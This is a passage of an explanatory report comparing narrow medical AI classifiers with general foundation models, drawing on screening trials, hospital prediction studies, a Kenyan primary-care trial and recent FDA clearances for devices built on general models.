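| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% fewer mammogram readings. Having one radiologist read each mammogram instead of two would have cut readings by 50%, so the software removed most of the second readings.

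MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI method passed narrowly. Lund University, which ran the trial, reports fewer interval cancers in its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The count was lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, though Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive only.

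The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it increases whenever screening finds more. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found then, perhaps at a later stage, and some might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

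Even with those doubts, radiologists did far less reading and found more cancers, with no loss of specificity. The trial's design depended on a narrow tool. Because Transpara gives one score for one disease, the researchers could write a simple rule for when to use a second radiologist and test it on more than 100,000 women.

The MASAI result applies to that rule used with Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. A program that upgraded and kept the same rule would send a different set of women to a second radiologist. It might well do better than MASAI did, but the trial didn't test that.

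It is hard to establish whether any general system has been through a trial of similar size and outcome, but there are signs that none has. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit from clinical AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software flags findings for a doctor. *Generative AI and large language models in medicine*, an editorial on 34 papers, lists prospective multicenter studies of outcomes that matter to patients among the priorities for the next phase of research.

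### Predicting readmissions and insurance denials at NYU

MASAI did not compare Transpara with a general model. Jiang, Oermann and Chen (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, made that kind of comparison for five predictions that hospitals use to plan care, beds and billing. From a doctor's note, a model had to predict:

- whether the patient would return to the hospital within 30 days of discharge
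- whether the patient would die in the hospital
- how long the patient would stay, in four ranges
- how heavy the patient's burden of chronic illness was, in five ranges
- whether the insurer would at first refuse the claim

A team at New York University trained a family of language models called Lang1 on hospital records and web text. The main model, Lang1-1B, has a billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The team fine-tuned it on past notes with known outcomes, tested it on notes from 2024, and compared it with general models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

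Without task-specific training (zero-shot), the general models did well only at predicting death, where the best AUROC was 0.942. On the other four tasks, zero-shot AUROCs ranged from 0.366 (worse than guessing) to 0.717. The fine-tuned Lang1-1B beat the best zero-shot result on every task, by 0.017 for death and by 0.237 for insurance denial. It also scored 0.036 to 0.068 higher than two general models that the team had fine-tuned on the same tasks, one of them 70 times its size.

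Lang1's zero-shot results on these tasks stayed near or below chance throughout pretraining, even as its reading comprehension improved. Most of its lead over the zero-shot models therefore came from fine-tuning on labelled examples, and pretraining on hospital notes made those examples more effective. Paschali, a researcher at Stanford, likewise told MedTech Dive that an imaging foundation model used "out of the box" may do worse than a more specific tool.

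Some of the test conditions favored Lang1. The team had no access to GPT-4o's probabilities, so it estimated them by asking each question ten times, which gives coarse scores and can lower AUROC. The team fine-tuned all of Lang1's weights but, because memory was limited, only a small set of added weights in the 70-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning also used at most the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each note, while discharge notes averaged about 1,000 words. A large model might have benefited more than Lang1 from the rest of the note.

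The general models are also old by now, and current ones may close the gap on tasks that depend mainly on medical judgment, as the small difference in predicting death suggests. Insurance denial seems harder to predict, because it depends on how particular insurers treat a particular hospital's claims, and little of that information is on the web. A more capable model would still need the hospital's own records. If the hospital supplied them, the fair comparison would be between the narrow model and a new general model fine-tuned on the same data.

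The study only partly supports keeping narrow classifiers. Each version of Lang1 fine-tuned for one task works as a narrow classifier, but it is built on a language model, and training one version on all five tasks together generally improved its results. Jiang and colleagues argue for small specialized models that a health system trains and runs in-house. They estimate that the computing for training Lang1-1B cost about $180,000. A hospital that owns its model also decides when to change it, which avoids unannounced updates.

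### Everything else in the image

The main objection to narrow classifiers is that a tool tested on one task gives no information about anything else in the image. Kawthalkar, in *Should I have become a radiologist?*, an essay based on an October 2025 talk, describes an abdominal CT with thousands of images, each showing at least 50 structures that can go wrong in many ways. Kawthalkar, a radiologist in England's National Health Service, considers mammography "the perfect candidate for AI" because a mammogram shows a limited range of diseases. He estimates that all currently available radiology AI tools combined do less than 1% of a radiologist's daily work. He also criticizes general models, but his criticism relies on tests of GPT-5 and earlier systems.

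False alarms add up as a hospital buys more narrow tools. If 20 tools each have 95% specificity and err independently, the chance that at least one raises a false alert on a normal scan is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Each tool also needs its own monitoring. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census, 56% of radiology departments said AI had made no difference to their workload and 37% said it had increased it, so MASAI's 44% workload saving is not typical.

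Defenders of narrow tools can answer that the gap does little harm if everyone knows about it. A radiologist who uses a bleed detector knows that it doesn't detect tumors, so she looks for them herself. A general system's omissions are harder to interpret. If its draft report doesn't mention a tumor, the radiologist can't tell whether the system checked for one and found nothing or failed to check. If the system usually mentions tumors, a busy radiologist may also be tempted to stop looking for them.

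This answer works only where a qualified person examines the rest of the image. With IDx-DR, no qualified person does. A system that also checked for glaucoma might have helped the six patients in IDx-DR's trial who had a possible sign of glaucoma but got a negative result, even if it was slightly less accurate at detecting retinopathy.

*Generalist large language models in a specialized world* suggests another response, in which a general model takes the request and passes each part to a specialized one. The specialized models would keep their measured error rates, but the general model would choose which of them to run. If it failed to call the glaucoma detector, that detector's sensitivity would not help the patient, so someone would have to test the general model's choices too.

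## The case for replacing them with general systems

A hospital that uses only narrow classifiers still needs someone to check images for everything those classifiers weren't built to detect. Supporters of general systems want software to do much more of that work. The idea goes back to April 2023, when Moor, Banerjee and colleagues proposed "generalist medical AI" in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*. They expected it to spread across medicine, "largely replacing task-specific models".

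Such a model would have three abilities that no single model had at the time. A user could give it a new task by describing the task in ordinary language. It would accept any mix of images, laboratory results and text. It would also use medical knowledge to work through unfamiliar cases and explain its answers. Moor told Stanford University (2023) that future devices would do "maybe a thousand tasks", including some their developers had not anticipated.

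Rajpurkar, a senior member of the 2023 team, made the case again in the journal *Radiology* in 2025 with the radiologists Dogra and Silva and the researcher Zhang. Some hospital radiologists and large developers now hold similar views. The four parts of their case are coverage, context, cost and progress.

### Coverage

In *Premature Autopsy*, Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that single-disease tools have changed radiology so little because radiologists have to look for many conditions at once. An abdominal CT scan of a patient with unexplained weight loss, for example, could show any of hundreds. He also describes a demonstration of arm-fracture software that found a break in the radius but missed one an inch away in the ulna, the other forearm bone, because the company had not trained it on the ulna.

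The tools a hospital can buy cluster around a few diseases. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of radiology models but only a minority of American imaging, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. A radiologist would need dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Rare findings may never get their own tool, because developers can't collect enough labelled examples and few companies would pay for an FDA submission on a disease that a hospital sees twice a year.

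Alibaba's DAMO Academy, a research institute in China, began by building separate, narrow CT models for cancers of the pancreas, stomach, colon and esophagus. Each new disease took two to three years of collecting cases, labelling, training and testing, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). Zhang Jianpeng, who led work on the colon model, wondered whether a lifetime would be long enough to cover every disease this way. At two years each, one team would need 292 years to cover 146 findings.

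The institute then built RADAR, a single model that covers 146 findings on abdominal CT scans taken with contrast dye. Like the image-reading part of Neuro-VL, RADAR learned to match scans with sentences from radiology reports, but organ by organ. It tests for a finding by comparing the scan with descriptions of the finding as present and as absent. Its average AUROC was 0.913 at the hospital where it was developed and about 0.895 at eight other centers. *RADAR* reports that the model's help raised the sensitivity of 26 radiologists by about 10% in a reading test.

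### False alerts from stacked tools

Covering more findings with separate tools also produces more false alerts. For *n* independent tools, each with specificity *s*, the chance of at least one false alert on a healthy scan is 1 − *s*ⁿ. With 14 tools, the number of conditions that Aidoc's abdominal CT product covers, that chance is 51% if each tool has a specificity of 95%, and 25% if each has 98%. The table extends the calculation to RADAR's 146 findings.

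| Specificity for each finding | At least one false alert, 14 findings | At least one false alert, 146 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 25% | 95% |
| 99% | 13% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 1.4% | 14% |

Independence means that a false alert from one tool doesn't change the chance of a false alert from another. Real tools probably aren't independent, because metal in the body or patient movement could set off several at once, which would concentrate the false alerts on fewer scans. With 14 tools at 95% specificity, the share of healthy scans that trigger an alert could range from 5%, if all the tools err on the same scans, to 70%, if no two do. The average is 0.7 false alerts per healthy scan in every case, so overlap changes how many scans are flagged but not how many alerts a radiologist has to dismiss.

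A single model that checks for all 14 findings with 95% specificity on each still averages 0.7 false alerts per healthy scan, the same as 14 separate classifiers with that specificity. It gives fewer false alerts only if its specificity is higher.

There is some reason to expect that a general system could raise fewer false alarms. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that labels surgical staples as hemorrhages because the staples cause bright streaks. A model that also recognizes staples could attribute the streaks to them and hold back the alert. A buyer can check whether this happens by asking what share of healthy scans the system leaves unflagged. An average AUROC, such as RADAR's, doesn't show that share.

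### Context

The same image can mean different things in different patients. Wachter recalls chest X-rays from the early years of AIDS on which a faint smudge might be nothing in one patient and a deadly lung infection in another. The radiologist decided partly by asking who the patient was. A narrow classifier whose only input is the image cannot use that information.

A bleed detector that processes each scan separately may flag the same known, stable bleed every time the patient returns. *Generalist radiology AI advancing finance operations and care*, a summary of the 2025 *Radiology* article, lists comparison with earlier scans as a feature that a general system must have, partly to prevent these repeated alerts. The system should also tailor its report to the doctor's question. If a doctor orders a brain MRI because of a seizure and the scan is normal, the report should address the parts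 of the brain that commonly cause seizures.

Neuro-VL can already compare a patient's scans over time to judge whether a disease is progressing. But a patient's history can also mislead a model, for example when the referring doctor has assumed the wrong diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues found that Neuro-VL resisted misleading assumptions more reliably than leading models from OpenAI and Google, so this ability varies between general systems.

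*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) warns that a general model given one clinical question may omit findings outside it, and argues that evaluators should test for such omissions. For example, if a doctor asks about a clot in the lung, the model may not mention a nearby tumor, and neither would a narrow clot detector.

### Cost

Developers of general models need less manual labelling because hospitals already hold millions of scans with written reports. RADAR was trained on more than 400,000 examinations and their reports, with no manual annotation. According to the University of Zurich's *Generalist AI for 3D CT*, CT-CLIP, a chest CT model trained on 25,692 scans and their reports, detected multiple abnormalities better than models trained on labels. The review *Artificial intelligence in aortic CT angiography* makes the same case for aortic disease, where single-task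 models are precise but use data inefficiently and often perform worse at new hospitals. A pretrained model needs only a small labelled set for each further task.

General systems need fewer labels, although the total amount of data they use is often very large. Some tasks also require extra training. Merlin, an abdominal CT model from Stanford, could predict diagnosis codes directly but needed more training to outline organs or draft reports, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*.

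Radiology Business' *Experts push for new generalist radiology AI models* reports that some companies charge up to $100,000 for a single tool. It also cites the 2025 *Radiology* article's warning that a hospital might find it cheaper to hire another radiologist. Wachter puts the usual cost at tens of thousands of dollars a year per tool. At $50,000 a year each, 11 tools would cost more than the $520,000 that the average American radiologist earned in 2025. Each tool also needs its own security review, installation, local testing and monitoring. A hospital would buy and install a general system only once.

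Local testing is harder to consolidate. A hospital that wants to know the error rate for each of 146 findings still has to collect cases of all 146. Approval might not get much cheaper either. Wachter estimates that FDA approval can cost more than $1 million for each condition the software is meant to detect. The *Radiology* article proposes that regulators clear a general system one function at a time. That would keep part of the cost, although Aidoc's clearance shows that one device can cover several conditions.

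There is also little evidence yet on what general systems save in practice. RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* reports that the same algorithm can have very different financial results depending on the task, the number of scans, staff costs and how insurers pay. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* (Dogra, Silva and Rajpurkar, 2024) argues that existing payment rules were designed around single-task tools and don't fit general systems, which do many tasks.

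### Progress

A general model's developer may release a better version within months, while an FDA-cleared classifier doesn't change until its manufacturer retrains it and, usually, seeks clearance again. The American Hospital Association has complained to the FDA that the 510(k) process limits how many indications a company can seek at one time, which may slow adoption and raise costs, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

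General models have also begun to outperform some specialized products on written medical questions. Seah's *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* discusses a *Nature Medicine* paper in which general language models beat two clinical AI tools on several benchmarks. Seah thinks it would be wrong to extend that result to radiology. He has an interest in that conclusion, as chief medical officer of Harrison.ai, which makes a specialized radiology model, but the benchmarks don't measure how well a model reads scans.

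The progress argument is weaker for regulated devices than for general models themselves. The rule that freezes a cleared classifier would also freeze a general system once the FDA had cleared it, except for changes authorized in advance. Narrow products improve too, as Transpara did between versions 1.7 and 2.1. But a general model's improvements can help with every task at once, and someone else pays for most of the research. A hospital that accepts each new release would, however, need to repeat its tests for every task.

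### AI Consult in Kenya

The best test of a general system in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship, see most of the patients. They treat conditions ranging from fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior doctor to consult.

Penda began with a narrow tool, a set of decision trees that it added to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020 to remind staff what to do for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that guideline adherence rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, partly because of other quality work at the same time. But the decision trees did not cover the variety of problems staff met each day, and large gaps remained in how staff took histories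 and made diagnoses.

Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, uses the general model GPT-4o. At set points in a visit, the software sends the clinician's notes to the model with a prompt that includes Kenyan treatment guidelines. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow means optional advice, and red means the clinician must read the alert before continuing. Penda set the alert thresholds by rewriting the prompt and adding examples. Early versions gave too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

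Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda, OpenAI and the Nairobi county government, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but chance could explain the difference.

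Korom and two colleagues from Penda then joined Agweyu, Mwaniki and others in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

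Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the team adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failure was more common with AI in the raw results but less common in the adjusted ones, possibly because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit to patients is probably modest.

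The clinicians' decisions did look better. Experts reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in the AI group. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Some of this difference may reflect better notes, since the tool prompts clinicians to fill in missing information and the experts judged care from the records. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient.

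Experts rated 91.8% of 1,000 red-alert responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, which may help explain why better advice did not clearly improve outcomes. GPT-4o is now an old model. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better, though a newer model could also raise a different number of red alerts from the same prompt.

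The trial showed that it is hard to measure how much general systems help patients. MASAI could count interval cancers because Transpara looks for one disease. AI Consult might prevent a few bad outcomes in each of many diseases, and no measure for a single disease would capture them all. Counting deaths and hospital admissions would, but these are so rare in primary care that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

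### Untested breadth and the alternative of no tool

Critics object that developers claim their systems can handle many findings before anyone has tested them on each one. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) observes that claims of "expert-level" performance typically rest on clean, single-task datasets full of common diseases with clear signs. *Foundation models for cardiovascular diseases and medicine* (Ye, Bronstein and Abu Hashish, 2026) calls the models' abilities in cardiology "promising but unevenly validated". Even RADAR, which has been tested unusually broadly, has a reported average that could hide poor results on some findings, and each outside center tested only 68 to 136 of the 146 findings.

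Many supporters of general systems accept much of this. Moor and colleagues warned in 2023 that general models would be "uniquely difficult to validate" and that checking one complex answer might take a panel of specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which wants generative devices to reach patients sooner, still asks the FDA to evaluate specific tasks instead of general "competency".

Proponents reply that general systems should often be compared with having no tool at all. For most rare findings, no validated narrow classifier exists. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD, so the alternative to AI Consult is usually a clinical officer working alone. Even well-funded hospitals are short of radiologists. Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, told Becker's Hospital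 Review in *How Northwestern Medicine spends 100 times less on AI* that many AI products solve the wrong problem, because the real one is this shortage. Northwestern's own system, which drafts reports, raised its radiologists' productivity on X-rays by an average of 15%.

This is a good argument for adding a general system where there is nothing else, provided someone checks that the system is better than nothing. The old mammography aids were not clearly better than nothing, and they covered only one disease. The argument is much weaker as a reason to remove a narrow classifier that works. DAMO Academy has kept its four cancer models alongside RADAR because they do a different job. The pancreas and stomach models, for instance, look for early cancer on scans taken without dye, often in people scanned for another reason.

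How the system compares with having no tool may also change as staff come to depend on it. Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the Zhejiang University hospital that helped develop RADAR, told 新智元 that junior doctors can write reports close to a senior doctor's standard with AI, but fall back to a junior's level without it. Xiao wants doctors to read each scan before consulting the model, which would help them keep their skills but save less time.

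## The case for a general model with a fixed list of answers

Several companies already sell a compromise between these two positions. The developer builds a device on a general model but restricts it to answers that someone has tested. The general model makes each answer cheaper to add, and the fixed list lets the developer measure sensitivity and specificity for each one.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for manufacturers, recommends a "generalist core" inside a "constrained shell" in its *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025). It recommends starting with triage because triage is easier to validate. In Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), Sham Sokka, chief operating and technology officer of the imaging company DeepHealth, similarly calls foundation models "important building blocks" for precise cleared products.

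Most of these supporters see the fixed list as a first stage. Aidoc, whose body CT device is the best-documented example of the fixed-list approach, is also developing software that would draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*).

The restriction can apply at different points. In Aidoc's CT device, the general model analyzes the scan but can report only listed findings. In UpDoc, an insulin app, a language model talks to the patient while fixed rules calculate the dose.

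### Aidoc's triage of body CT

The FDA cleared BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body on January 7, 2026. According to the summary attached to the FDA letter, Aidoc fine-tuned a single module from its CARE foundation model on images labelled for each finding, then locked the module.

The hospital sends the software a CT scan of the chest, abdomen or pelvis from a patient aged 18 or over. The module checks for 11 findings:

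- diverticulitis, appendicitis and abscesses
- loss of blood supply to the bowel, or gas in its wall
- blockages of the small bowel, the large bowel or the urinary tract (by a kidney stone)
- injuries to the spleen, liver or kidney, and pelvic fractures

For each suspected finding, the software sends a flag and a small, unmarked preview image. The radiologist then opens the original scan. The device cannot report findings outside its list of 11, mark a spot on the scan, or remove a scan from the queue. Aidoc's commercial product covers 14 conditions, including three that the FDA had cleared earlier.

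Aidoc tested the software alone on 1,769 stored scans from six American sites. Each finding had a test set of 280 scans, about half positive, and some scans appeared in more than one set. Three senior radiologists provided the reference standard. The AUROC exceeded the goal of 0.95 for every finding. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0% for obstructing kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injuries, and specificity from 95.7% for abscesses to 99.3% for large bowel obstruction and kidney injuries. No finding had more than 141 negative scans, so the specificities are approximate. The confidence interval for abscess specificity is 91.0% to 98.4%.

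Because Aidoc scored each finding separately, the summary doesn't give the share of scans that would get no false flags. The 11 false-positive rates add up to about 27 false flags per 100 scans that have none of the findings. Aidoc also tested four other thresholds for each finding. The table averages the results for all 11 findings at the default threshold and the two extremes.

| Threshold setting | Average sensitivity | Average specificity | False flags per 100 scans with none of the findings |
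|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 92.8% | 79 |
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 27 |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 99.7% | 3.5 |

Aidoc (2026) advertises an average sensitivity of 97% and an average specificity of 98%, and adds that they can reach 98.5% and 99.7%. The higher figures match the averages at opposite ends of the table, so a hospital could not have both at once.

Alerts in the study took 45 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds for the predicate, an Aidoc tool that checks only for aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). The FDA accepted the two times as comparable because both alerts arrive long before a radiologist would normally reach the scan. Aidoc did not test whether radiologists open flagged scans sooner or whether patients do better.

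### The claim of ten times fewer false alerts

Aidoc's device checks for 11 findings, so it needs a lower false-alert rate for each finding than a device that checks for only one. Elad Walach, the company's chief executive, made this point when Aidoc submitted the device to the FDA.

In its January announcement, Aidoc claimed "roughly an order-of-magnitude reduction in false alerts" compared with "best-in-class, single-condition solutions". Its product page instead uses "prior generation point solutions" as the comparison, which are easier to beat. Aidoc cites no head-to-head study in either place. The only study mentioned in the announcement is the one behind the FDA clearance, which compared the device's speed, but not its accuracy, with that of another product.

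The claim is also hard to reconcile with the published rates. At the default setting, the average false-positive rate is 2.4% per finding. A tool with ten times that rate would have a specificity of 76%, below the 80% that Aidoc's device had to exceed. The best narrow tools have much lower false-positive rates than that. Aidoc's bleed detector, for example, had a rate of about 1% in the Stockholm comparison, though that is a different task.

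Changing the threshold can also greatly reduce false flags. Aidoc's device gives over 20 times as many false flags at its most sensitive setting as at its most specific. The company may have unpublished hospital data that support its claim. A buyer would need results for the old and new tools on the same scans, at the same sensitivity, to check the claim.

### UpDoc's insulin instructions

The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, as a prescription dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA summary describes how it works:

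1. A clinician enters the patient's plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them, and what to do about symptoms or very high or low blood sugar.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. A glucose meter can also send readings directly.
3. A separate part of the software, the Clinical Service, applies the clinician's rule to these data. Unless the clinician sets another limit, it can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time.
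4. The patient receives the next dose or another instruction from the plan, such as to eat something sweet or call the clinician.

If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The summary does not mention a language model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. McGuireWoods discusses the December clearance alongside this announcement, but Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) leaves open whether the announcement referred to a later clearance. Innolitics infers from UpDoc's patents and the FDA documents that a language model turns the conversation into structured data, and that fixed rules then use the data to calculate the dose.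 News reports in 2024 named GPT-4 and Google models as parts of UpDoc's technology, but the public FDA record doesn't identify a model, version or prompt.

UpDoc submitted software and cybersecurity tests, along with studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. It did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a change plan that requires future versions to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

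This evidence mainly covers the calculator and the app's design, and it supports the claim that the language model cannot invent a dose. The model can still give the calculator a wrong fact. Innolitics considers this the main risk, and neither FDA document reports how often it happens. Suppose a patient's target on waking is 80 to 130, and she says that her glucose was 180 after dinner and 110 when she woke up. If the software records 180 as the morning reading, it will apply the doctor's rule correctly to the wrong number, and may raise her insulin when the dose should stay the same. The 20% limit makes such an error less dangerous but doesn't prevent it.

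A randomized trial at Stanford tested a voice-based system for managing insulin prescriptions. The trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it cannot show how accurately newer language models record what patients say.

### Two more cleared devices

The FDA cleared a2z-Unified-Triage in November 2025 to flag seven findings on abdominal CT scans. According to Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage*, which reproduces the FDA record, the company tested the device on 675 scans from 12 sites. Each finding was present in 11% to 17% of the scans, which is closer to ordinary practice than the half in Aidoc's test. The device did very well on pancreatitis, with an AUROC of 0.994, but less well on free air, a sign that the bowel may have burst. For free air, its sensitivity was 89.3% and its specificity 88.6% at the balanced setting, so it would falsely flag free air alone on about 11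 of every 100 scans without it.

DeepHealth's Chest XRay, cleared in September 2026, marks suspected abnormalities on the image for the radiologist reading it, so it can influence the diagnosis more directly than a triage tool can. Its list has four broad categories: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the center of the chest, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs. Imaging Technology News reports that the same underlying model already analyzes more than 2.8 million examinations a year in Europe, but wide use is not evidence of accuracy.

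### Why few FDA summaries mention a foundation model

Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) found the phrase "foundation model" in only two FDA summaries published by May 1, 2026, both for Aidoc devices. One covers the body CT device, and the other covers a tool the FDA cleared in February to flag a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and shoulder fractures or dislocations.

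Innolitics lists 12 other devices that may use such models. The summaries for four of them mention related techniques, such as pretraining without labels. For the other eight, Innolitics relied on press releases, research papers or the number of findings a product covers. Some of these guesses are weak. The list includes Paige Prostate, although Innolitics notes that the cleared version uses an older method. It also includes a2z's device, which the company's founders publicly call a "generalist system" but whose FDA summary refers only to deep learning.

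The clearest case of missing disclosure is Aidoc's aortic dissection tool. Its 2025 summary described a deep learning algorithm, but the 2026 summary for the body CT device, which used that tool as its predicate, states that Aidoc had fine-tuned both from a foundation model. Similarly, an announcement carried by The ICE Community says Aidoc built its rib fracture tool on CARE1, the first version of its foundation model, but the tool's FDA summary doesn't mention that model.

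Innolitics thinks manufacturers deliberately use familiar terms, such as "deep learning", to make a new device look more like its predicate. Vague wording also reveals less to competitors. Innolitics sells advice on this kind of submission, so it knows the practice well but also has a reason to present it as clever strategy. The wording of a public summary doesn't show that a company hid anything from the FDA, whose reviewers see the full submission.

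A buyer still gets error rates for the listed findings, whatever model the product uses, but may not learn who controls that model or which other products use it. The company HOPPR, for instance, offers its foundation model to other device makers. A hospital might buy two tools from different companies, expecting each to catch the other's mistakes, without knowing that both use the same foundation model and may fail on the same scans. The hospital also can't tell whether its own past scans were used in pretraining, which could make a local test too easy. A buyer of UpDoc would want to know what happens when the language model's supplier withdraws the current version.

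### The breadth that a fixed list gives up

Supporters of general systems can object that a fixed list of answers gives up most of what they wanted. RADAR checks for 146 findings, while Aidoc's clearance covers 11. A radiologist can't ask Aidoc's device about a twelfth finding or give it the doctor's reason for ordering the scan.

Even a capable model must be tested on enough positive scans before a finding can be added to the list. Aidoc's test used about 140 for each finding. If a hospital sees a disease twice a year, 70 such hospitals would need a year to collect that many. Rare diseases may therefore stay off the list for the same reason they never got a narrow classifier.

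The companies also can't add findings on their own. The database record *K252970 BriefCase-Triage* shows no authorized change plan for Aidoc's device. The FDA authorized a plan for a2z's device, but Innolitics notes that it covers improvements to the model, not new findings.

Defenders of the fixed list can reply that it grows faster than a set of separate tools. The FDA took 112 days to decide on Aidoc's 11 findings, and cleared the four-finding device seven weeks later. DAMO Academy needed two to three years for each of its cancer models, although that included data collection and training, which the FDA's review times leave out. Defenders can also argue that an unrestricted device would flag other findings without making them any better tested, so nobody would know the error rates of those flags.

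That reply is convincing for triage, where each false flag interrupts someone and a short list can cover many common emergencies. It is weaker for rare diseases, because a radiologist puzzled by an unusual scan might reasonably want an untested suggestion, as long as she knows it is untested.

### Findings that are not on the list

Defenders of narrow classifiers worry that staff will forget what the device doesn't check. Aidoc's device can flag appendicitis, which isn't on a2z's list, while a2z's can flag pancreatitis and cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder), which aren't on Aidoc's. Both devices read the same kind of scan, so whether a patient's emergency is flagged depends partly on which product the hospital bought. The model may even be able to detect a disease that isn't on its device's list, but the radiologist sees the same blank result as for a healthy patient.

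Manufacturers answer that a triage device never removes a scan from the queue or lowers its priority, and that a radiologist still reads every scan. These safeguards protect patients from a missed diagnosis better than they protect them from delay. If three flagged scans move ahead of a patient with unflagged pancreatitis, she waits longer than she would without the software, even if all three flags are false.

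The human check may also weaken as lists grow, because it is harder for staff to remember which 14 conditions a device covers than to remember that a bleed detector looks only for bleeds. Aidoc markets its product as "comprehensive" and a "safety net", which could encourage staff to assume it checks for everything urgent.

A device can also have an explicit response to unlisted problems, as UpDoc does when it locks. An imaging device could include an answer such as "other urgent abnormality", which its developer could test like any other. DeepHealth's broad categories already do this in part, because an "abnormality in the space around the lungs" can include diseases that nobody listed individually. But a broad flag is less informative, and a catch-all category might produce many false alarms.

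UpDoc's lock works only if the software records the symptom. If a patient mentions chest pain while describing breakfast, and the language model logs only the breakfast, UpDoc will still calculate the next dose.

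## What a fixed list of answers guarantees

A fixed list stops a device from giving an answer its developer never planned for. It doesn't ensure that the device picks the right answer, or that answers with a stated probability of 90% are right nine times in ten. The list's guarantee depends partly on how the software turns a model's output into a listed answer.

### How models assign probabilities

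A narrow classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If class i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all K classes. A bleed detector that gives "bleed" a logit of 2 and "no bleed" a logit of 0 would report 88% and 12%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even for an input that fits neither class. Given a scan of a knee, the detector would still divide 100% between "bleed" and "no bleed", unless other software rejected the scan first.

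A generative model spreads its probability over every string of text it could write. It builds the text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it applies a softmax to its whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. For an input x, the probability of the answer y₁ … yₙ is

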